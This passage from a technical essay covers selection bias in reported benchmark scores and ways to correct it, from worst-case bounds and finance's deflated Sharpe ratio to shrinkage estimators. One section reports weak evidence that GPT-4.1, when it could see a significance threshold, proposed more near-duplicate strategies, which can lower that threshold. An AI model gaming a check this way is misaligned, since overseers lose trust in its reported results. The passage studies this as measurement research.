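Xu and colleagues calculated the exact inflation for two models that answer 500 tasks independently of each other. The inflation was 1.25 points when the true accuracies were 50% and 50.5%, and the weaker model won 43% of the time in simulations. It was 0.008 points when the true accuracies were 50% and 60%. The formula gives the same values to within rounding. For three equally spaced candidates, Smith and Winkler's corrected table gives an inflation of 0.21 standard errors at a spacing of two standard errors, where the best candidate wins 92% of the time. At a spacing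 of three standard errors, the inflation is 0.07 standard errors.

Choosing the best candidate inflates its score most when all the candidates are equally good, whatever their number and pattern of correlation. The winner's error can never exceed the largest error among the candidates, and it equals that largest error when the candidates are equally good. When true accuracies differ, σ√(1 − ρ)κ_K is therefore an upper limit on the inflation.

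The number of candidates close to the top then matters more than the total number. Xu and colleagues prove this for models that fall into tiers of equal quality with clear gaps between them. With enough tasks, the inflation of the top score depends only on the errors within the top tier. If 5 of the 20 checkpoints were equally good and the other 15 were far behind, the team should use κ_5, which gives an inflation of 1.1 points instead of 1.8.

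Their estimates for real leaderboards show less inflation when one model is clearly ahead. Two parts of the customer-service benchmark Tau2-Bench each have 114 tasks and 7 models. On the retail part, five models were too close to separate, and the estimated inflation of the top score was 2.2 points. On the telecom part, one model was clearly ahead, and the estimate was 0.18 points. The telecom leader's score of 98% also contributed to the lower estimate, because scores that high vary less. Close contests are common. In 6 of the 14 benchmarks studied, the ten leading models (or all of them, if there were fewer) were within three standard errors of one another. Ten equally good models with independent errors would be expected to spread about that far by chance.

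### Worst-case limits

The formulas so far assume normal errors. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) drops that assumption and bounds the average of the largest error using only the variances. The bound is c√V, where V is the sum of the K candidates' error variances and c is a constant. The constant is sharp for a given kind of distribution if no smaller one works for every distribution of that kind. Earlier work had found the sharp constants for arbitrary errors and for independent, identically distributed errors. The paper adds those for nonnegatively correlated errors and for independent errors whose distributions may differ. The proof checker Lean has verified all its theorems.

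The last column below applies each constant to the 20 checkpoints, for which √V is 9.8 points.

| Errors | Sharp constant c | Limit for 20 checkpoints (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any dependence | √((K−1)/K) | 9.5 |
| No pair negatively correlated | (K−1)/K | 9.3 |
| Independent | √((K−1)/(2K)) | 6.8 |
| Independent and identically distributed | (K−1)/√(K(2K−1)) | 6.7 |

Scores on shared items usually belong in the second row, so the team's limit would be 9.3 points, about five times the 1.8 points calculated for normal errors. The limit is so high partly because V includes the noise shared by all candidates, which doesn't affect which one is chosen. The paper also gives a limit that removes this shared noise by subtracting the variance of the candidates' average error. In the example, that limit is 4.2 points.

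The rest of the excess arises because a worst-case limit has to cover unusual distributions. In the worst case for arbitrary errors, each time one candidate chosen at random gets a large positive error and all the others get the same small negative one. Adding a common error of the right size to every candidate cancels the negative correlations and gives the worst case for the second row. In the worst case for independent errors, one candidate has no error, while the others usually have small losses and occasionally have large gains. Benchmark scores, which are averages over many items, do not behave like this.

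A limit can be even looser if it uses the wrong summary of the errors. de la Pena and colleagues state their limit in terms of the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the candidates' errors. In the example, that eigenvalue mostly measures the shared noise, and the limit is 21.6 points. Using the largest single variance instead would reduce it to 5.4 points.

To compare their limits with actual selection, Viakhirev and colleagues ran one 7-billion-parameter language model in eight configurations, combining two levels of output randomness, prompts with and without worked examples, and answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each configuration answered between 500 and 4,000 items from each of four benchmarks, and they treated its average on those items as its true accuracy. They also scored sets of 16 small classifiers on standard datasets. They drew random items from all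 these results 20,000 times in each of 448 settings, varying the number of candidates from 2 to 16 and the total budget from 16 to 1,024 items.

In half of the settings, all candidates answered the same items. In the other half, the budget was split so that each candidate answered its own items. Separate items produced a median of 4.85 times as much optimism as shared items, where the paper defines optimism as the reported score minus the best attainable value. Sharing items was better in all 220 comparisons precise enough to judge.

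Sharing items reduces the inflation in two ways. It lets every candidate be scored on all the items, which reduces each standard error by a factor of √K, and it makes part of the remaining error cancel. If the team with 20 checkpoints split its 500 items into 20 groups of 25, each score would have a standard error of 9.8 points, and the inflation would be about 18 points, ten times as much as with shared items.

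The table shows some of the results for eight candidates and a budget of 64 items, in percentage points. Regret is the best attainable value minus the true value of the candidate chosen, so optimism and regret add up to inflation.

| Candidates and test | Items per candidate | Optimism | Regret | Inflation | Average largest error | Worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, MMLU-Pro | 64 shared | 3.09 | 0.44 | 3.53 | 5.15 | 14.86 |
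| Language model, MMLU-Pro | 8 separate | 18.87 | 2.54 | 21.41 | 24.07 | 31.78 |
| Language model, GSM8K | 64 shared | 1.09 | 0.48 | 1.57 | 4.27 | 10.92 |
| Language model, GSM8K | 8 separate | 6.87 | 0.45 | 7.32 | 17.59 | 23.34 |
| Classifier seeds, digits | 64 shared | 0.82 | 0.31 | 1.13 | 1.62 | 5.17 |
| Classifier seeds, digits | 8 separate | 2.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | 3.16 | 11.04 |

MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The classifier seeds are copies of one small classifier that differ only in the random numbers used in training.

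The theorems bound the average largest error, which equals the inflation only when all candidates are equally good. Otherwise, the luckiest candidate is sometimes too weak to win, so its error doesn't affect the reported score. On GSM8K with shared items, the largest error averaged 4.27 points, while the winner's error averaged 1.57. Optimism is lower than the inflation by the amount of the regret.

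Subtracting the worst-case limit would therefore correct far too much. For MMLU-Pro with shared items, the corrected estimate would average about 11 points below the winner's true accuracy. In the middle half of settings with shared items, the limit was between 4.5 and 11.7 times the optimism. Viakhirev and colleagues recommend the constants as ceilings rather than predictions, and the average largest error stayed within its limit in every setting.

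A model with normal errors and the same covariances usually predicted the measured optimism much more closely. The measured optimism was typically about 60% of this prediction with a total budget of 16 items, and 96% with 1,024. The model did worst with very few items and scores near 100%. For the classifier seeds with eight separate items each, it predicted 7.58 points of optimism, but the measured value was 2.11. A score cannot exceed 100%, and at least one of these accurate classifiers almost always answered all eight of its items correctly. With 500 items and an accuracy of 60%, neither the number of items nor the 100% limit is a serious problem.

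These results come from one language model and several sets of small classifiers, and the only noise comes from which items were drawn. A set of models of very different sizes could behave differently.

### A predicted 1.30 points and a measured 0.27

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, examined a selection error in their own software. Their program, Orcetra, tries many standard machine-learning models on a table of data and keeps the best. They compared it with two established programs, FLAML and AutoGluon. Orcetra chose its models by their scores on the same test rows used for the final result, while the other two chose theirs on training data. In this comparison, Orcetra had the best result on 57.1% of 513 datasets.

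The authors first estimated the resulting inflation as σ√(2 ln K), with σ the standard error of one model's accuracy and K = 40. This gave 1.30 percentage points, which they presented as an upper limit because the models shared their test rows. They then repeated the search, choosing the model on a separate validation set and also recording every candidate's test score. On 79 classification datasets, the highest test score was on average 0.27 points above that of the model chosen by validation. The gap was zero on two thirds of the datasets and reached 3.25 points on one.

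Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the fivefold difference to the shared test rows, but other causes also matter. The new searches covered a median of only 16 models, and κ_16 is 1.77, compared with 2.72 for √(2 ln 40). That change alone reduces 1.30 to about 0.84. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.8, as in the checkpoint example, the figure would fall further, to about 0.38. Real differences in quality among the models could account for the rest.

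As the paper notes, the two figures also measure slightly different things. The limit compares the top score with the average of equally good candidates, while the measurement compares it with a candidate already selected by validation. The two comparisons agree on average when the candidates are equally good, but here validation could pick out the better models.

The measured gap also grew more slowly with K than the formula for equal candidates predicts. On the 58 datasets with full records, it was 0.11 points for the first 2 candidates, 0.13 for the first 10 and 0.27 for the first 80, while κ_K increases more than fourfold from K = 2 to K = 80. Few searches reached 80 candidates, so the 0.27 figure partly reflects shorter searches.

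Subtracting 1.30 points would have overcorrected by about a point on average. The limit is more useful for deciding which results need checking, since a lead above it is unlikely to come from selection alone. A lead below it may be real, but the test scores alone are not enough to establish that. Orcetra's median lead over its better competitor in the original comparison was only 0.10 points, so even the smaller, measured bias could determine the winner in many comparisons. In the new searches, changing only the selection rule lowered Orcetra's share of wins from 37.5% to 32.7%. Most of the fall from the original result, however, occurred because Orcetra had been using far more computing time than its competitors.

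### How inflation builds up during an evaluation

An evaluation can also be followed item by item. Suppose the team keeps a running total of right answers for each checkpoint and can change its choice after every item. de la Pena and colleagues define the selection premium as the average amount that the next item adds to the highest total because the leader may change. For equally good candidates, let u_k be the amount by which candidate k's total is above or below expectation so far, and Y_k the same quantity for the next item alone. The premium is

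E[max (u_k + Y_k)] − max u_k.

The average premiums, summed over all n items, equal the inflation of the winner's total. The premium is largest when all candidates' totals are equal, and zero when the leader is too far ahead for one item to change the winner.

For normal errors, item i contributes to the bias in proportion to √i − √(i − 1). The 26th item adds less than a tenth as much as the first, and the first quarter of the items produces half of the total. A limit that treated every item like the first would be too high by a factor of √n, or about 22 for 500 items. For 500 items, the first 22 produce only about 21% of the bias, so the paper's formula does not support its conclusion that the bias accumulates mainly during the first √n items.

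As the evaluation gets longer, the inflation in the winner's total score grows, but the inflation in its percentage score shrinks. With 20 equally good checkpoints, the winner's total is too high by 4.6 items after 125 items (3.7 percentage points), 9.2 after 500 (1.8 points) and 18.3 after 2,000 (0.9 points). The percentage inflation falls faster if one checkpoint is truly better. For two checkpoints with a true gap of 1 point, going from 500 to 2,000 items reduces it from 0.43 to 0.10 points, compared with a fall from 0.55 to 0.28 for two equal checkpoints. A worst-case limit that ignores true gaps therefore overstates the inflation by a larger factor as the evaluation grows.

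The team could not reduce the inflation by discarding the early items. The final choice depends on all 500 answers, and the items are in random order, so the winner is on average just as lucky on the last item as on the first. Its score on the last 375 items alone would still be 1.8 points too high on average.

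## What happens when the portfolio correction is applied to a selected score

To apply the investor's correction, a team would substitute its number of candidates K for the number of assets p in the portfolio formulas. With 20 checkpoints and 500 items, the concentration ratio is y = 20/500 = 0.04, and the factor √γ is 1/√0.96, or about 1.02. In the example, where every model's true accuracy is 60%, the top score averages 61.83%. A correction that works should reduce the apparent gain of 1.83 points to about zero.

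### Putting K in place of p

The theorem behind √γ is about returns, and the closest equivalent here is the gain over the baseline. Dividing that gain of 1.83 points by 1.02 leaves 1.79, so the correction removes about 2% of the error.

The team could also divide the accuracy itself. That gives 60.58%, which looks much better, but the answer depends on whether the result is written as an accuracy or an error rate. Dividing the error rate of 38.17% by 1.02 gives 37.40%, or a corrected accuracy of 62.60%, which is higher than the reported one. Excess returns don't have this problem because they are measured from a natural zero, which is what the money would have earned without risk, whereas accuracy can be counted up from 0% or down from 100%.

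The value of 60.58% is close to the truth only because the example has 500 items. Dividing by √γ lowers a score by roughly K/(2n) of its value, which shrinks as 1/n, while the inflation shrinks as 1/√n. The division would remove 5.3 points with 125 items, where the inflation is 3.7 points, and 0.3 points with 2,000 items, where the inflation is 0.9.

The portfolio correction also has an additive part, because noise in the estimated means adds y to the squared Sharpe ratio. Worthless assets therefore have a reported Sharpe ratio of about √y, even before the covariance matrix adds anything. To convert this into points, the team would multiply √0.04 by a checkpoint's own noise on a single item, which is 0.98 × √500, or 21.9 points. The result, 4.4 points, equals the checkpoint's own noise of 0.98 multiplied by √K, and subtracting it overcorrects badly.

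| Method | Corrected accuracy (%) | Corrected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.83 | 1.83 |
| Divide the gain by √γ | 61.79 | 1.79 |
| Divide the accuracy by √γ | 60.58 | 0.58 |
| Divide the error rate by √γ | 62.60 | 2.60 |
| Subtract own noise × √K | 57.45 | −2.55 |
| **True values** | **60.00** | **0.00** |

The formula fails when there are more candidates than items. For 1,000 prompts and 500 items, y is 2 and 1/(1 − y) is −1, which has no real square root. Selection still inflates the best score in the same way. If the prompts had as much noise of their own as the checkpoints, the best of the 1,000 would score 0.98 × 3.24 = 3.2 points too high.

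### No matrix to invert

The investor and the team both choose weights c to maximise cᵀx̄, where x̄ holds the sample means (average returns for the investor, scores for the team). The investor may choose any c that satisfies the risk limit cᵀSc ≤ σ₀², while the team must choose from K lists of weights, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

The factor 1/(1 − y) arises because the investor's limit depends on S, which comes from the same noisy data. The team's K lists do not depend on the data, so its procedure cannot produce this factor. A team may estimate how its checkpoints' errors vary together to work out its own noise. It then uses the covariance matrix to calculate a deduction, not to choose a checkpoint, so an underestimated eigenvalue cannot affect which one it picks.

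The additive part of the correction is too large because an investor searches a much bigger set than someone choosing the best checkpoint does.

### Gaussian width

Mathematicians measure the size of a search set by how well its best member fits pure noise. Let T be the set of permitted weight lists, and let g be a list of independent standard normal draws. The Gaussian width of T is

w(T) = E[max cᵀg], with the maximum taken over all c in T.

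*Localized Gaussian width of M-convex hulls* (Bellec, 2017) uses this definition. *Estimation in high dimensions* (Vershynin, 2014) takes the maximum over differences between two members of the set, which changes the width only by a constant factor in the cases below. If all candidates are equally good and each candidate's own noise is independent with standard deviation s, the inflation is s × w(T).

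If T contains every list of p weights whose squares sum to 1, the best choice c points in the same direction as g. Then cᵀg equals the length of g, so the width is the average of that length, which is slightly less than √p. If T contains only the K lists with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the width is the expected normal maximum κ_K, which is at most √(2 ln K).

| Number of assets or candidates | Width for all directions | Width for single candidates |
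|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.42 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 9.97 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 3.24 |

Vershynin interprets the square of the width as an effective dimension. By this measure, a free search over 20 weights has about 19.5 dimensions, and a choice among 20 checkpoints has about 3.5. The √K deduction in the example was too large because it treated a choice from a list as a search in every direction.

Other sets of allowed weights fall in between. An investor who may buy or short any one of 20 assets chooses the largest of 20 absolute values. *Small-Ball Marginals Do Not Control Restricted Eigenvalues by Euclidean Gaussian Width* (2026) proves that the largest of m absolute normal draws averages at most √(2 ln 2m), which is 2.72 for 20 assets, compared with 2.45 without short selling. If at most s of p assets may have nonzero weights, Vershynin gives a width of order √(s ln(2p/s)).

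Allowing averages of the candidates does not increase the width, because a weighted average of 20 numbers, with positive weights that sum to 1, cannot exceed the largest of them. The investor's set is larger because the limit applies to risk, not to the sum of the weights. At the same risk, the investor can hold √20 (about 4.5) times as much in total by spreading it evenly over 20 uncorrelated assets as by holding only one. Negative weights also let the investor profit from assets with unlucky returns.

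### The best asset and the best mix of assets

The same difference appears when both procedures use financial data. For 20 uncorrelated assets with no true excess return, observed over 500 periods, the optimised portfolio has an in-sample Sharpe ratio near 0.20 per period, while the best single asset has one of about 1.87/√500, or 0.08. Nearly all of the 0.20 comes from the larger search set, which alone gives 4.42/√500, or 0.198. Inverting the covariance matrix adds the remaining 2%. With 200 assets, the optimised portfolio's ratio rises to 0.82 and the best single asset's to 0.12.

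Correlation between assets widens the gap between picking the best asset and optimising a portfolio. In *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*, Pav (2019) shows that when true Sharpe ratios are small, the errors in the sample ratios are approximately normal with covariance R/n, where R is the correlation matrix of the returns. If every pair of assets has a correlation of 0.8, the largest of the 20 ratios averages only 0.037, because the assets share most of their noise. The optimised portfolio still has a ratio near 0.20, because it can hold one asset and sell another short, which cancels the movements they share and leaves only their differences to exploit.

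A fund manager who picks one of 20 existing strategies needs a different correction from one who optimises weights across all 20, even if both use the same table of returns. Finance researchers have developed the two corrections separately.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Investment researchers backtest a trading strategy by simulating it on past prices. They often try many strategies and report the best. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a correction for this selection and for returns that are not normally distributed.

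It starts with a threshold, the Sharpe ratio that the best of K worthless strategies would be expected to show:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ_E) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K) + γ_E Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ke))].

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the K trials, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, e is 2.718, and γ_E is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, 0.577, which is unrelated to the random-matrix γ. The expression in square brackets approximates κ_K. For 20 trials it gives 1.90, and the exact value is 1.87.

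The deflated Sharpe ratio then compares the best observed ratio, SR, with the threshold:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − a₃SR + (a₄ − 1)SR²/4) ),

where T is the number of periods, and a₃ and a₄ are the skewness and kurtosis of the strategy's returns. The square root in the denominator adjusts the standard error for lopsided returns and extreme values. Researchers commonly require a DSR of at least 0.95.

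These formulas do not contain the ratio of assets to observations. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) turns the threshold into a rule for how much data a search needs. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than about 45 independent strategies should expect the best to have an annual Sharpe ratio above 1, even if all are worthless. Optimising weights across 45 worthless strategies would give a ratio of about 3 from the same data, even with known covariances. If the number of strategies doubles to 90, a researcher who picks a single strategy needs about 6.2 years of data to keep the expected ratio at 1, while one who optimises the weights needs 90 years, up from 45 years.

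The same threshold works well for the checkpoints if the team measures it from the average of the 20 scores rather than from zero. Noise that all checkpoints share does not spread their scores apart, so √V measures only each checkpoint's own noise, about 0.98 points. Multiplying this by 1.90 gives a deduction of 1.86 points, close to the true inflation of 1.83. Finance's correction for selection is therefore nearly right in this example, where its correction for optimised weights fails. It would be less accurate if the checkpoints differed in quality, because true differences increase V, and therefore the deduction, but reduce the inflation.

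The DSR is a test and does not estimate how the chosen strategy will perform. *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion* points out that such thresholds correct for noise fit but not for estimation error.

### Automated strategy searches

A language model can propose and test a hundred strategies in about an hour, so a result can come from many trials that nobody counted. Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that records every trial and uses the count in the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR). GPT-4.1 proposed strategies for 453 large American stocks, using data from 2017 to 2021. After 102 trials, the best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69, above the threshold of 1.21, but its DSR was 0.86, so it failed the test. From 2022 to 2025 its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding the stocks in equal amounts.

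A strategy that fails the test may still have value. In five shorter searches of 18 trials each, every winning strategy made money in the later period, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but none passed. Clearly distinguishing a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 from zero takes about eleven years of data, before any allowance for selection.

Passing also doesn't prove that a result is genuine. Gençay deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's returns, and it passed with a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of 1.00. A deduction for selection corrects only for luck, so it wouldn't correct a benchmark score that was high because the model had trained on the test items. Gençay suggests applying the same record-keeping to coding agents and other automated searches, but has tested it only on trading.

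The count can also become so large that almost nothing could pass. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counted 545 trials and had 139 days of test data, which gave a threshold Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4 a year, far above that of any strategy tested. It used the theoretical error of a single Sharpe ratio in place of V, because most of the earlier trials had produced other kinds of measurements, from which V could not be computed. This treats all 545 trials as independent, which probably makes the threshold too high. An extended study with 1,620 trials would raise the threshold by only about 10% for the same number of days. The random-matrix factor is undefined for 545 trials and 139 observations.

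### How a search can lower its own threshold

The threshold is proportional to √V, the standard deviation of all the trials' scores, so a search can lower it by adding trials that score near the average. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) calls this variance dilution. Adding one trial with the average score to a search of N trials reduces √V by a fraction of about 1/(2N). The threshold's other factor grows with the number of trials, but the added trial raises it by a fraction of only about 1/(2N ln N), so the threshold falls once N exceeds e.

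Suppose a search has made 30 trials and then adds 30 near-copies of an average strategy. The spread falls by 30%, the factor for the number of trials rises by 13%, and the threshold falls by about 21%. The best strategy may now pass, although nobody has learned anything new about it. The checkpoint team could lower its deduction in the same way without meaning to. If it saved 20 more checkpoints that scored close to the average, the deduction would fall from 1.86 to about 1.50 points.

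Gençay tested this by inserting 30 near-average duplicates into recorded searches. The threshold fell by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio. Setting a minimum for V in advance reduced the fall to 0.05, and a rule that the threshold may never decrease prevented it entirely. There was also weak evidence that a language model might discover that duplicates lower the threshold. When GPT-4.1 could see the threshold, 69% of its strategies were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it could not see the threshold and 64% when the threshold could not fall. There were only three runs in each condition, so these differences could be due to chance.

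In 37 runs of the main experiment, the system applied the threshold during the search and could report that it had found no strategy. It did so in 36 of them. The 16 runs without a threshold all reported a strategy. The chosen strategy's later Sharpe ratio was not clearly different from zero in any of the 53 runs. The experiment included no strategy known to be good, so it does not show how often such a threshold would reject one.

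About 100 trials in these searches contained only 6 to 8 effectively independent series of returns, so a threshold based on 100 was higher than necessary. Gençay still used the full count. If the system adjusted the count for similarity during the search, duplicates would lower both factors of the threshold.

### Tuned weights bring the dimension count back

Some teams use an evaluation set to tune continuous values as well as to choose from a list. For example, they may tune the weights used to combine several models' predictions in an ensemble. They may also merge several fine-tuned copies of one base model by multiplying each copy's changes by a tuned coefficient and adding them all to the base model. The number of tuned values, d, then becomes relevant again.

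In *Aggregation for Gaussian regression*, Bunea, Tsybakov and Wegkamp (2007) compared ways of combining M fixed predictors using n observations. They measured how much squared error learning the combination from data adds in the worst case, even with the best possible procedure. The table applies their rates to 20 predictors and 500 observations. The rates leave out constant factors, so only their relative sizes matter.

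| What the data decide | Rate | Value for M = 20, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Which single predictor to use | (ln M)/n | 0.006 |
| Weights for at most 3 predictors | 3 ln(1 + M/3)/n | 0.012 |
| Positive weights summing to at most 1 | M/n if M ≤ √n | 0.04 |
| Any weights | M/n | 0.04 |

Fitting positive weights adds as much error here as fitting unrestricted ones, although averaging did not increase the Gaussian width. This is because the squared error of a mixture is not a weighted average of the predictors' errors. It has a minimum somewhere among the mixtures, and the fitting procedure searches the region around that minimum. When the region's radius is small, Bellec's bound on its width is the radius times √M, so all M directions count near the minimum.

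The random-matrix factor does apply if a team fits unrestricted ensemble weights by least squares, because least squares inverts the sample covariance matrix of the models' predictions. Suppose the predictions are normally distributed and the best combination leaves an error variance of σ². With d weights, n items and y = d/n, the average squared error tends to σ²(1 − y) on the fitting data and σ²/(1 − y) on new data. For 20 weights and 500 items, the error is 4% below σ² on the fitting data and about 4% above it on new data. For 250 weights and the same 500 items, the error on new data would be four times the error on the fitting data. The same problem arises if a team fits weights to combine several reward models, which are models trained to score outputs, and evaluates the combination on the data used for fitting.

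Merging coefficients do not have such an exact formula, but a correction of order d/n has a simple justification. Suppose the true score varies smoothly with the coefficients and has a peak. Noise in n items shifts the measured peak by order 1/√n in each direction. Near a peak, the score changes with the square of the distance, so each coefficient raises the reported score by order 1/n and lowers the true score by a similar amount. The size of the correction is known for log-likelihood, where the average per item is too high by d/n in large samples under standard conditions. The Akaike criterion corrects for this, and *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion* explains its factor of 2 as one part for noise fit and one for estimation error.

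*EvoGM* (2026), for instance, uses an evolutionary search to merge 8 or 10 models. If a team tuned one coefficient for each of 8 models on 500 items, the correction for log-likelihood per item would be d/n = 8/500 = 0.016. For accuracy, the team would have to multiply this by an unknown constant, which depends on how steeply accuracy falls from its peak as the coefficients change and how noisy the estimate of that slope is.

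The argument also assumes that the peak stands out clearly from the noise. If the true score hardly depends on the coefficients, the inflation is of order √(d/n) instead, which is much larger. For example, with y = 0.016 and known covariances, noise raises a true Sharpe ratio of 0.30 to 0.326, but raises a true ratio of zero to about 0.13. The argument also assumes that the search finds the coefficients with the highest measured score. A team that compares 50 merges fixed in advance is choosing from a list, so κ_50 (about 2.25) applies however many coefficients each merge contains.

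Recent merging papers vary in what they tune and on which data. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) acknowledges choosing the rank of a matrix by accuracy on the same eight tasks it reports. Accuracy was 89.30% at rank 12, 89.45% at rank 16 and 89.22% at rank 20, and the paper uses rank 16. Choosing 16 over its neighbours therefore added at most about 0.2 points, compared with a lead of 0.98 points over the closest competing method. Differences between fine-tuning runs could amount to a point or two, and the paper considers them a greater threat to that lead.

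*CORAM* (2026) varied one coefficient separately for each set of benchmarks and reported the best average. The average changed little near the best coefficient, and a coefficient set by a rule scored at most a fraction of a point lower. Choosing the best coefficient can therefore have added little to the reported results.

Counting every value tried would exaggerate the inflation in such sweeps, because neighbouring coefficients give nearly identical models with nearly identical errors. *αTransfer* (2026) uses 16 evenly spaced values for a standard one-coefficient method, and *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) tries up to 100, choosing the best on a validation set. In a geometric example, 100 unrelated candidates have a Gaussian width of 2.51, but 100 points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 have a width of only 1.25, and adding more points would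 not raise it. For a fine grid over one coefficient, d = 1 is therefore a better description than K = 100.

Many searches combine selection with tuning. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) screened eleven merging methods at default settings and then tuned the most promising ones, some more than others. Neither K nor d alone describes this procedure, and a method with more settings to try has more chances of a lucky validation score. Evolutionary searches test many merges, so each test must use little compute. *Model Merging* (2026) describes methods that estimate a merge's score from a subset of items. Using 50 items instead of 500 would make d/n ten times as large, unless the estimation method recovers the lost precision.

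The d/n approximation is no longer useful when there are enough coefficients. *CoMerge* (2026) tunes 1,445, which would give a ratio of 2.9 if they were tuned on 500 benchmark items. It instead tunes them on examples from the training sets of the models being merged, so the tuning does not fit the noise in the benchmark items. *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (2026) uses 200 items per task to choose which models to merge, another 200 to set the coefficients, and a held-out test set for the final score, so that score needs no correction for either step.

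## Corrections that use the item-by-item scores

For 20 equally good checkpoints, the right deduction is κ_K times the own noise. But a team rarely knows whether its candidates are equally good or how strongly their errors are correlated. It can estimate both from a table it already has, with a row for each of the n items, a column for each of the K candidates, and a 1 for each right answer or a 0 for each wrong one.

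The average of a column is that candidate's score, and the average of a row measures how easy the item was. To measure the own noise, the team subtracts the row and column averages from each cell and adds back the average of the whole table. The remainder is the part of the answer not explained by the item's difficulty or the candidate's general accuracy. The sum of the squared remainders, divided by (n − 1)(K − 1), estimates the own-noise variance for one item. Dividing again by n gives the variance for a whole score. For the 20 checkpoints and 500 items, this should be about 0.96 squared points, or a standard deviation of 0.98 points.

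### Subtracting noise from the spread of scores

Suppose now that the 20 checkpoints differ in quality and that their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. True differences produce part of that spread and luck produces the rest. The two are independent, so their variances add, and the team can subtract the part it has measured:

true variance = 1.5² − 0.98² = 2.25 − 0.96 = 1.29.

The true accuracies therefore have an estimated standard deviation of 1.14 points. The reliability, which is the share of the observed variance that comes from differences in true accuracy, is 1.29/2.25 = 0.57.

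This step is like the additive part of the investor's correction, which subtracts 1/n for each of the p assets. The variance of the scores is also a sum of squares over all the candidates, and noise adds a known amount for each one. The same subtraction fails on the top score because that score contains only one candidate's noise.

The team then keeps 57% of each score's distance from the group average:

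corrected score = group average + 0.57 × (score − group average).

With this spread, the best of 20 scores leads the group mean by an average of 1.87 × 1.5 = 2.8 points. Shrinkage reduces that lead to 1.6 points, a deduction of 1.2. For normal scores, the deduction averages κ_K s²/S, where S is the observed standard deviation and s is the own noise. When all candidates are equally good, S equals s and the formula becomes κ_K s, as before. The threshold in the deflated Sharpe ratio, which uses the observed spread, would deduct the whole 2.8 points.

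Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, apply the same rule to online experiments that compare several versions of a product. They compute a separate reliability for each version, shrink its score further if it has less data, and then choose the winner, so the version with the highest raw score can lose first place. The 20 checkpoints all have equal noise, so shrinking doesn't change their order.

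Shrinkage works even for a selected candidate. If the true accuracies come from a normal distribution with a known mean and variance, the shrunken score is the candidate's expected true accuracy given all the scores. Those scores also determine which candidate wins, so knowing that a candidate won adds no information. This is Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy with the prior estimated from the candidates themselves, which is called empirical Bayes.

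The correction is uncertain because the prior is estimated from only 20 scores. The variance of 20 scores has a standard error of about a third of its value. If the variance were a third lower or higher than 2.25, the reliability would be 0.37 or 0.68, and the corrected lead would be 1.0 or 1.9 points.

If the checkpoints are equally good, the observed variance falls below the noise variance slightly more than half the time. The team then sets its estimate of the true variance to zero and gives every checkpoint the group average. In the remaining cases, it keeps part of a lead that is due entirely to luck. The corrected top score is therefore about 0.2 points too high on average, compared with 1.8 points before correction.

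### A candidate that is far ahead

Berman and colleagues describe this kind of shrinkage as the Bayesian analogue of the James–Stein estimator, which dates from 1961. That estimator keeps the fraction

1 − (K − 3)s²/Σ(X_k − X̄)²

of each candidate's distance from the average, where X̄ is the average score. In the example this is 0.62 instead of 0.57. For four or more candidates with independent normal errors of equal size, the estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true accuracies are. The guarantee covers the total over all candidates, however, and the estimate for one outstanding candidate can get worse.

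Suppose 19 checkpoints have a true accuracy of 60% and one has 66%. The best one is 5.7 points above the group average, a lead so large that selection hardly inflates its score. This lead also increases the spread of the scores, but the reliability is still only about 0.65. Shrinkage therefore reduces the 5.7 points to 3.7, giving an estimate of 64%, which is 2 points below the checkpoint's true accuracy.

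Tweedie's formula, which Bradley Efron applied to selection bias in 2011, shows what went wrong. If f(x) is the density of observed scores across candidates and the noise is normal with variance s², then the expected true accuracy of a candidate with score x is

x + s² × (slope of ln f at x).

When f is normal, the slope grows in proportion to the distance from the average, which gives the fixed-percentage shrinkage above. When f has heavy tails, meaning that very good or very bad candidates are more common than in a normal distribution, the slope is much flatter far from the average. For example, the tails of a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom fall as the inverse fifth power of the distance. If f does the same, the formula subtracts about 5 × 0.96/5.7 = 0.8 points from the leading checkpoint instead of 2.

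*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) allows for such tails by giving each experiment's true effect its own variance, drawn from an inverse-gamma distribution. The true effects follow a Student t distribution when averaged over those variances. An extreme result then probably belongs to an experiment with a large variance, so it shrinks less. Twenty scores are too few to estimate the shape of the tails, so a team would have to assume it or estimate it from many earlier runs.

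Shrinkage can also be too weak when the candidates vary widely. Xu and colleagues simulated 100 leaderboards modelled on the 173 entries of SWE-bench Verified, so they knew every model's true accuracy. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average, and an empirical Bayes correction removed only 0.32 points of that, or about 22%. This is probably because the entries range from very weak to very strong. Most of the spread in scores then reflects real differences, so the reliability is close to 1 even though the top few models are nearly equal. Checkpoints from one run are usually more alike.

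### Simulating the largest error

A team can also estimate the inflation directly, by using the table to generate artificial errors:

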